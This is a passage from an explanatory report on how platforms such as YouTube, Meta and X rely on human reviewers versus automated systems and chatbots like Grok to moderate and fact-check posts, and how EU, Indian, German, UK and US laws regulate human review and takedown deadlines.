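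A platform could do the same with posts whose truth experts have already settled, pairing some with a wrong recommendation and others with a right one. It needs both, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score on a test with only machine errors. If a team caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the platform would know the true catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The result would probably overstate how well reviewers usually do, since claims that experts have settled are easier to look up than a rumour that began an hour ago.

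## What happened where human review was cut back?

Cases where platforms had fewer reviewers can also show what reviewers contribute. YouTube lost much of its review capacity in the spring of 2020, and Meta has been replacing reviewers with LLMs since 2025. On X, users ask chatbots whether posts are true, and nobody checks the answers before they appear. These were not controlled experiments, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing reviewers from the effects of other changes.

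### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube normally used software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, the company let the software remove many videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rules. Removing only as many as the remaining reviewers could check would have kept mistakes rare but left more harmful videos up.

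The software used classifiers rather than LLMs, so its error rate is mostly of historical interest. But working out such an error rate is still just as hard.

| | April–June 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 9.0 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | – | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of removals that users appealed | – | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | – | 25% | 50% |
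| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Software first detected 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). But the first-quarter total was low. The second-quarter total was only 27% higher than the 8,988,500 removals that Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives for the same months of 2019, before the pandemic.

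Appeals nearly doubled too, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported. Removals had also nearly doubled, so users appealed almost the same share of them as before. The share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed changed more, rising from a quarter in Q1 to half in Q2. YouTube restored 161,000 videos in Q2, about four times as many as in Q1.

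Nobody can calculate from these figures how many removals were wrong. If the software was wrong as often about the videos nobody appealed as about those people did, YouTube wrongly removed about 5.7 million videos. If everyone with a good case appealed, the total was 161,000. The true number is probably in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal but many don't bother. The appeal figures for the two quarters also may not be strictly comparable, because in June 2020 YouTube stopped counting appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

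The lack of reviewers was only one cause of the extra mistakes. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. This in effect lowered the threshold for removal just as YouTube lost the reviewers who would have caught the resulting errors. None of the figures measure the benefit, which is the number of harmful videos removed that would otherwise have stayed up.

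YouTube did try to reduce the harm from its mistakes. It stopped issuing strikes, its penalties for creators who break the rules, for videos that software had removed without review, unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules. It also put more resources into appeals. As reviewers came back, YouTube sent them to what it called "the highest impact areas", which roughly matches the deferral rule for when reviewers are scarce.

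### Meta replaces reviewers with LLMs

YouTube's shortage was temporary, but Meta wants to permanently reduce its reliance on human reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are based on LLMs and that the contractors include Accenture. Meta said it would deploy the systems once they consistently did better than its current methods, and that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

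Meta described its early tests as promising. The AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and it found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. All of the company's examples concerned scams, impersonation, hijacked accounts or sexual solicitation, and none involved deciding whether a claim about the world was true.

*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, published by The Decoder, cites a *Financial Times* report that LLMs had taken over roughly half of human review requests in 2025 and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality, saying its LLMs made 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

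Those percentages come from Meta's own tests, and nobody outside the company has verified them. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included.

Even if the 13% is right, an average can hide much worse results for some users. In this invented example, human reviewers are equally good in every language and the LLM is not:

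| | Share of decisions | Human errors per 100 | LLM errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90% | 10 | 8 |
| Other languages | 10% | 10 | 15 |
| All languages | 100% | 10 | 8.7 |

The LLM makes 13% fewer errors overall, but people who write in the less common languages suffer 50% more of them.

In warnings the *Guardian* published in November 2026, several Meta employees said anonymously that the company's AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some moderation teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. One employee tried to discuss a problem with a team and found that the whole team was gone.

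Insiders complained to the *Financial Times* that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate ways to measure the performance of the LLMs it uses for moderation. Meta rejected the criticism, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The LLMs learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If Meta keeps cutting review, it will have fewer new human decisions to train and test the models, even as slang and rumours keep changing.

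Meta's own *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. That allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces. Because Meta divides by all content instead of all removals, the figure doesn't show how often a removal is wrong. The rate was steady in late 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

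Outsiders may soon find Meta's figures harder to interpret. The company estimates how much harmful content remains on its platforms from labelled samples, and it plans to use AI to help with this. Changes in labelling can shift the estimates considerably. In late 2025, the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. If similar models both moderate posts and label the samples, they may miss the same violations, and the published figure would then be too low.

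#### Counting takedowns

The campaign group Repro Uncensored, which collects reports of digital censorship, recorded 210 takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms, or about 86 a month, nearly five times the monthly rate of the year before. Infobae found that the group's total for those six months, 657, covers every platform the group monitors, in 44 countries, though some accounts of the *Guardian*'s story attribute all 657 to Meta.

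Calculating Meta's error rate would require knowing how many decisions it made and how many were wrong, which a count of reported cases does not provide. The count can rise because more people have heard of the group or because more countries are holding elections. A reported takedown may also be correct or unrelated to AI. In Brazil, where the group recorded the removal of accounts supporting President Lula shortly before the second round of the election, Meta said most removals followed court orders or election rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

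The group's appeal records may be more worrying than its takedown count. Infobae reports that 296 of the cases involved an appeal, and that the group could document a reply in only 98 of them. It is not known whether a person wrote any of those replies. Meta says users can appeal, but eDiscovery Today's blog post *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026) quotes a notice telling users that Meta would permanently delete their information and that they could not request another review. It is unclear from the notice whether a person had already looked at the case.

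None of these figures separates misinformation from other content. Meta's claims and its employees' warnings could both be true, because an AI that is better on average can still be worse at judging satire, political content or posts in Amharic. Error rates by language and policy would help show whether this is happening, but Meta has not published them.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

On X, users can bypass reviewers by replying to a post, tagging the chatbots Grok or Perplexity, and asking whether the post is true. The chatbot usually answers publicly within seconds, and unlike an AI-written note, its answer doesn't need raters' approval.

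Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to the two chatbots between February and September 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. They cite Mei and colleagues (2026), who found that people used Grok mainly to look for information and check facts. *@GrokSet* (2026), another study of conversations with Grok, found that people's posts received significantly more likes and replies than Grok's posts in the same threads.

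The chatbots can confirm that a post is accurate, whereas X never displays a Community Note for that purpose. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. Only 3.3% of all the posts in their main sample displayed a Community Note. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people doubt enough to ask about are accurate, and a system that only flags falsehoods can't confirm them.

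#### How often are they right?

An early version of *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues, compared the chatbots Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. According to the abstract, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that in this version Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

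By that measure, Grok-3 agreed with a professional almost as often as another professional would. But this is a weak standard, because professionals agreed with each other on only 59% of posts. An agreement rate also gives the same weight to a chatbot inventing an event as to two fact-checkers disagreeing about whether a claim is false or merely misleading.

The two chatbots often disagreed with each other as well. On posts both had rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% of posts one rated the claim true and the other false. In 2026, Wack and Warren found closer agreement when they asked Perplexity's Sonar model about a sample of posts Grok had already judged. On the posts Sonar could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But two models that search the same web can easily make the same mistake.

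Readers usually can't check Grok's answer without researching the question from scratch. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. Most people who ask Grok therefore see an explanation without its sources, as did the readers in Si and colleagues' study, who did badly whenever the model was wrong.

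#### Breaking news

An average over many posts also hides the situations where a wrong answer matters most. In the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. The video is one of the cases in DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which documents incorrect fact-checks that Grok gave users.

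The problem persisted a year later. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how, during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, users asked Grok whether pictures were genuine. Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. At other times it was right and cited professional fact-checkers, including the organisation Factnameh. The difference may partly depend on whether fact-checkers had already published a verdict that Grok could repeat.

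Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises readers not to trust Grok on a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict, though it accepts that the chatbot may be right more often than wrong over many posts. It suggests that users' requests to Grok would be better used to find posts for fact-checkers, since a post that attracts many requests probably deserves their attention, whatever Grok answers. The requests would then work like the flags in CURB, and X already uses them this way to choose posts for AI note writers.

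#### Newer models

Results for newer models look better, but the tests mostly use claims that people have already checked. *Althea* (2026) includes a comparison of tools on ten claims, which is far too few to rank them. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, got all ten right, Google's AI Mode missed one, and Perplexity's Sonar and an ordinary Google search each missed two.

A much larger test gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to pick which of six ratings PolitiFact's staff had given each claim. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that they struggled but, as its title indicates, did better with selected evidence. Much of a chatbot's success may therefore depend on work people did earlier, even though nobody reviews the answer.

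#### Fewer volunteers

The chatbots may also be reducing human review indirectly, because people who get an answer in seconds have less reason to write a Community Note or wait for one. In a working paper, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*.

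Three months is a short period for judging a trend, and other causes are possible. Renault and colleagues also noticed that proposed notes dropped substantially after Grok arrived, but they don't claim Grok caused the drop. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that attract notes, which suggests the two systems mostly do different work.

### What unreviewed answers do to readers

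DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 that no person had reviewed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the experiment had 2,159 participants and 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. But it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%, so it confirmed only 15% as true. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that its fact-checks did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones.

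He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, repeated the idea with a much better chatbot. The chatbot used GPT-5.1, searched the web and began every answer with a verdict. The 705 participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. Each could use only news outlets on its own side and was told to cite fact-checkers where possible. Everyone in the first study used both versions, and participants in the second chose one. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbot gave the right verdict on 80–91% of headlines.

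These are the average changes in trust:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot lowered people's trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. When a headline was false, a wrong verdict raised trust at most about half as much as a right verdict lowered it. The chatbot's mistakes therefore reduced trust in accurate news more than they increased trust in false news.

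This helps to explain why ChatGPT 3.5 was so little use. Using the first study's figures and leaving aside unverifiable verdicts, a chatbot must be right on more than about 51% of true headlines to do more good than harm (0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96)). ChatGPT 3.5 gave the wrong verdict on true headlines more often than the right one. The GPT-5.1 chatbots were well above 51%, so on average they helped.

But He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checkers' websites and 38% of their true ones from fact-checking organisations. The chatbots could therefore often find a verdict that people had already reached, which they could not do with a new rumour. If a chatbot were right about breaking news less than about half the time, and people trusted it just as much, it would on average lower their trust in true reports.

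Participants could also tell which way a chatbot leaned, but this made little difference to how far they followed it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by LLMs improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. When the researchers named the chatbot, however, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The two studies may differ because people care more about a famous name than about a slant they have to detect for themselves.

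Participants in He's experiment had to use the chatbot and gave their new rating immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts or how people react to an answer they come across while scrolling. It also didn't test a version in which a person checked the chatbot's answers first, so it can't show how much harm a reviewer would have prevented.

On X, a single wrong reply from Grok probably does less damage than a wrong note, because so few people see it. But Grok answers everyone who asks. He and colleagues found that their chatbot gave different users highly consistent verdicts on the same headline. If Grok is similarly consistent, a mistake about a popular post will reach thousands of people through separate replies, and a moderator who deleted one reply would leave the others in place.

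## What does the law require of human review, and how fast must platforms act?

YouTube's decision in 2020 to let software remove videos without human review would still be broadly lawful in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It lets platforms moderate posts automatically if they tell the author and offer a complaint procedure that isn't fully automated. Other laws give platforms only hours to remove certain content, which can leave little time for a person to check it.

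### Automated decisions under the Digital Services Act

If TikTok's software removes the polling-day video by itself, Article 17 requires TikTok to send the uploader a statement of reasons no later than the date the restriction begins, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The statement must give the rule the video broke, the facts TikTok relied on and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the video or took part in the decision. If somebody had reported the video as illegal, Article 16 would require TikTok to tell that person about any automation too.

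The uploader then has at least six months to complain. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't make it "solely on the basis of automated means". This human review therefore happens only after the platform has acted, and only if somebody complains.

"Supervision" may also require less than the word suggests. Article 20(6) doesn't require a person to investigate every complaint from scratch, so an LLM could presumably draft verdicts for staff to approve. The EDPS would consider that meaningful oversight only if the staff improved the decisions. The Act also sets no deadline in hours. A platform must handle complaints in a timely way and reverse mistakes "without undue delay", so a video might still be restored too late to help a voter.

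A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts removed.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and its possible rate of error, a figure missing from the Australian reports that Davies reviewed. The largest platforms in the EU must also break down the accuracy indicators by language, which could expose the kind of problem that Meta's employees described. Since 2026, platforms have used a common template that also records whether they upheld or reversed decisions after complaints, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA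 Rules*. But Article 15 doesn't define an error rate, so a platform might divide its mistakes by all posts, as Meta does, instead of by removals.

### Demotions, labels and notes

Articles 17 and 20 cover demotion and other restrictions on visibility as well as removal. A platform that secretly demotes a post for breaking its rules therefore violates the Act. It is less clear whether Article 17 covers provisional measures taken while a fact-checker reviews a post. The article applies when a platform restricts a post because it is illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms, and a platform could argue that it hasn't yet decided either point. The post's author could reply that the post has already lost its audience.

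Whether a warning label counts as a visibility restriction depends on the label. A screen that hides a video until the viewer clicks probably does, but a link to the election office below the video probably doesn't. The Commission's database of statements of reasons includes labelling among the visibility restrictions that platforms can report, which suggests a fairly broad reading of the term.

A Community Note probably falls outside both articles, because attaching one doesn't depend on a finding that the post is illegal or breaks X's rules, and the post stays up. The author of a wrongly noted post therefore seems to have no right under the Act to a statement of reasons or a complaint process supervised by staff. Lost revenue may be an exception, since X announced in 2023 that posts with notes would no longer earn their authors a share of revenue, and Article 17 also covers restrictions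 on payments. The author would still have to show that X imposed the restriction because the post broke its terms.

The raters do give human approval before a note appears, so X has more human review here than these articles require.

### Lawful falsehoods

The DSA doesn't ban misinformation, most of which is lawful. It covers lawful falsehoods partly through each platform's own terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the Act defines content moderation to include action against posts that break those terms, as well as against illegal content. Article 14 requires platforms to explain how they use algorithms and human review to enforce their terms, and to enforce them with due regard to freedom of expression.

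In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). So platforms largely decide which false posts the Digital Services Act's safeguards apply to. If a platform dropped its rule against a type of lawful falsehood, it would have no decisions under that rule to explain or review.

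Articles 34 and 35 limit that freedom for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess at least once a year how their services endanger elections, public debate, public health and other interests, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Recital 104 of the Act's adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, names disinformation as one possible risk. Under the same recital, regulators may consider a platform's unexplained refusal to join a code of conduct, but joining doesn't prove compliance. X left the EU's disinformation code in 2023, while the code was still voluntary.

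These duties concern the design of the whole service, so they cover Community Notes. In December 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X that covered, among other issues, the effectiveness of the notes against information manipulation. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over paid verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, rather than the notes.

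Article 36 gives the Commission extra powers in a crisis, defined as a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. An ordinary election wouldn't qualify. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms to assess their contribution to the threat and take proportionate measures against it. The platform chooses the measures, which could include adding moderators or displaying reliable information more prominently. The measures can last three months and be extended once, by up to three more. The Commission can't use this article to order the removal of a particular rumour. It can also encourage platforms to agree in advance on voluntary protocols for spreading reliable information quickly.

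### What the figures show

Platforms submitted 3.80 billion statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* in the 180 days to early September 2026. The database classifies 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or roughly nine million a day.

Online marketplaces account for much of the total number of statements, so the 43% figure doesn't show how often software alone decides misinformation cases. Kieran Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, an independent analysis, finds that Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. If the number were 200 million, those removals would make up almost a third of all statements.

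Platforms have also reported automation inconsistently. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes earlier studies that found that X reported no automated decisions to the database, although its transparency reports described some. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but none in the database.

The individual statements don't settle the matter either. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that each one records whether detection and the decision were automated, and has a required field for the facts behind the decision. But many cite only a violation of the platform's terms, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. The Act requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but gives no benchmark. A user whose post is judged false might not even learn from such a statement which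 claim the platform considered false.

The Commission also reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them, nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, neither percentage is an error rate.

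Several enforcement cases have concerned complaint handling. In June 2025 the Commission made commitments by the marketplace AliExpress binding, including some about its complaint system. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made appeals ineffective by not letting users explain their case or supply evidence. A reviewer who can't see the uploader's link to the election office may well repeat the software's mistake. In November 2025 Ireland's media regulator opened an investigation into X's complaint system, including whether users could appeal when X refused to remove a post they had reported. None of these cases depended on whether enough human judgement went into the decisions, so the meaning of Article 20(6) remains largely untested.

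### The AI Act and the GDPR

The EU's AI Act has the more detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias specifically. Awareness may not be enough, because people in the experiments readily accepted wrong explanations.

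Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The nearest item covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A classifier that removes false polling dates could affect an election without being intended to influence it, so Article 14 probably doesn't apply to it. The EU has also postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

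Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can already apply to moderation. It restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or the person's explicit consent justifies such a decision, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

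Suspending a journalist's account might affect them enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but removing one holiday photograph rarely would. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to a shadowban. X's software had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account, which he used professionally, after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material.

Having an employee approve the software's answer doesn't necessarily exempt a company from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A classifier's score could also count if moderators almost always followed it, though the judgment didn't concern moderation.

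### India's three-hour deadline

Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours instead of 36 to comply with a court or government order to remove unlawful content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The deadline for acting on user complaints about sensitive matters, such as nudity and impersonation, fell from 24 hours to two, according to a government statement reported in ThePrint's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026).

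The three-hour rule covers contempt of court, defamation, related incitement and anything else the law prohibits, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026). A false post isn't covered just because it is false. But under the same amendments, platforms that offer tools for making synthetic media must prevent unlawful uses, including realistic fakes that misrepresent a person or an event in a way likely to deceive. Large platforms must also check users' declarations about synthetic content with technical tools, according to the Indian law firm JSA (2026).

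When no court is involved, a government official in India makes the main human judgement. The official must give the legal basis and the exact location of the post, according to The Indian Express' *Why Kunal Kamra approached Bombay HC against Sahyog Portal, amended IT Rules*. The platform then has three hours to find any mistake. India requires large platforms to have people oversee the automated tools they use to find child abuse material and copies of removed content, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone else will review an official's order.

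A platform that disobeys risks its legal immunity for what users post. JSA notes that removing content under the rules doesn't endanger that immunity, even when software does it. In the earlier deferral example, leaving up a false post counted as a loss of 1 and removing a legitimate one as a loss of 3, so a platform without a reviewer removed posts whose probability of being false was above 0.75. If the probability is instead that a post is unlawful, and leaving up an unlawful post adds a penalty of 9, removal becomes the better choice above 3/13, or about 0.23. If there were time for an accurate review that added a loss of 0.2, the platform would review any order whose probability of being right was between 0.02 and 0.93. So in this example the penalty favours removal, and the short deadline leaves no time for a review that could prevent mistaken removals.

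Many of the posts platforms have blocked in India look legitimate. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) reports that X has notified scores of users since February 2026 that some of their posts are no longer visible in India. Much of the blocked material was satire or came from opposition politicians. In OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026), experts link the speed of such takedowns to the new deadline.

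But the increase began before the deadline changed. Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. Court orders accounted for over 22,000 of them. An unnamed Meta employee told the Indian news site Newslaundry that the company has to comply with government notices or lose its immunity. If so, a longer deadline might not have kept many more posts online. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of more orders, we would need to know how often platforms rejected orders before and after February, and nobody seems to have published that.

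Users have little chance to correct a mistake. Instagram restricted reports by the news organisations Scroll and *The Hindu* about people injured by pellet guns in Kashmir, citing only India's IT rules. Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, said that inspectors had sent notices about his posts without their superiors' knowledge.

The courts haven't resolved the matter. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, the government portal for sending takedown notices, and X appealed. On 11 September 2026 the Bombay High Court indefinitely postponed a separate challenge by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani, according to *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026).

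India's government had also tried to judge falsehood directly. In 2023 it changed the rules to create a fact-checking body for claims about the government. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck down the rule that September.

### Germany's 24 hours and the EU's one hour

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force from 2017 until the DSA largely replaced it in 2024, required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks normally had seven days for less obvious cases, but could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false. The law covered listed crimes, including incitement to hatred and criminal defamation.

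In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21% of the items reported under the German law and YouTube about 27%, although critics had expected networks to delete anything users reported. Those figures don't show how many of the removals were wrong. The law punished systematic failures to handle complaints rather than single wrong decisions, which gave networks more room to reject complaints.

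In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a stricter rule that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove hate speech and some other illegal content. The rule had not yet taken effect. The Council reasoned that the short deadline, the difficulty of judging legality and the threat of a penalty for each failure would together give platforms an incentive to remove lawful posts.

Since June 2022, the EU has required platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. The rule covers material such as incitement to terrorism and bomb-making instructions, and exempts journalism, research and art. Platforms must preserve what they remove for six months so that they can restore it after a successful challenge. If a platform exposed to terrorist content uses software to find it, the regulation requires safeguards, particularly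 human oversight and verification.

The one-hour limit is a poor model for misinformation because an authority has already judged the material before the hour starts, and because a bomb-making manual is easier to recognise than a false rumour. It also doesn't guarantee quick action after a post appears, since the authority first has to find the post and write the order.

### The United States

The First Amendment protects many false statements from government punishment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to include, remove or label in a feed can also be protected expression. A law requiring human approval before a platform removes lawful posts would therefore probably face a constitutional challenge.

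Texas came closest to the EU's approach with a 2021 law that requires large platforms to explain removals and decide appeals within 14 business days. In *Moody*, the Court sent the challenge to that law back to the lower courts without settling whether a state can require those explanations.

Another federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts and for good-faith removals. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to block a California law that would have made large platforms remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report. The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It requires no human review and protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, which gives them an incentive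 to remove images when in doubt.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 concentrates on illegal content and on protecting children. Platforms must remove illegal posts "swiftly" once they know about them, but the Act sets no general deadline in hours. They have no general duty under the Act to remove lawful misinformation seen by adults. The Act did create an offence of sending a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial harm and without a reasonable excuse. People who believed the false stories they shared after the Southport attack wouldn't have committed that offence, and a moderator can rarely tell what someone believed.

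The Act requires a complaints procedure but has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 20(6). For software that detects known child abuse images, the regulator Ofcom recommends that people review an appropriate share of the matches.

The Act goes further than the DSA in protecting recognised news publishers. Once Ofcom has put the largest services on its register, they must generally notify a publisher and consider its response before removing its content. A platform can act first if it reasonably believes the content would expose it to liability. A similar rule might have delayed Facebook's demotion of the *New York Post*'s laptop story if it had covered demotions and applied in the United States. The same delay would also give false stories from recognised publishers more time to spread.

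### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction and law | Duty of human review | Deadline | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, after the action | No fixed number of hours | Illegal content and breaches of a platform's terms, including false posts its terms prohibit |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A right to human intervention in certain significant automated decisions | No takedown deadline | Any, if the decision seriously affects a person |
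| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Effective oversight during use, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | No takedown deadline | High-risk AI systems, probably not ordinary moderation |
| EU, terrorist content regulation | Human oversight and verification where platforms use software for specific measures | One hour after an order | Terrorist content |
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act (largely replaced in 2024) | From 2021, a new reviewer for challenged decisions | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, usually seven days otherwise | Listed crimes |
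| India, IT Rules | Oversight of some automated tools, but no guaranteed independent review of each order | Three hours after an order, two for certain sensitive complaints | Unlawful content, including some deceptive synthetic media |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | A complaints procedure, and advance notice for news publishers on the largest services | "Swiftly" | Illegal content and content harmful to children |
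| United States, federal law | No general duty | 48 hours for intimate images | No general duty to remove misinformation |
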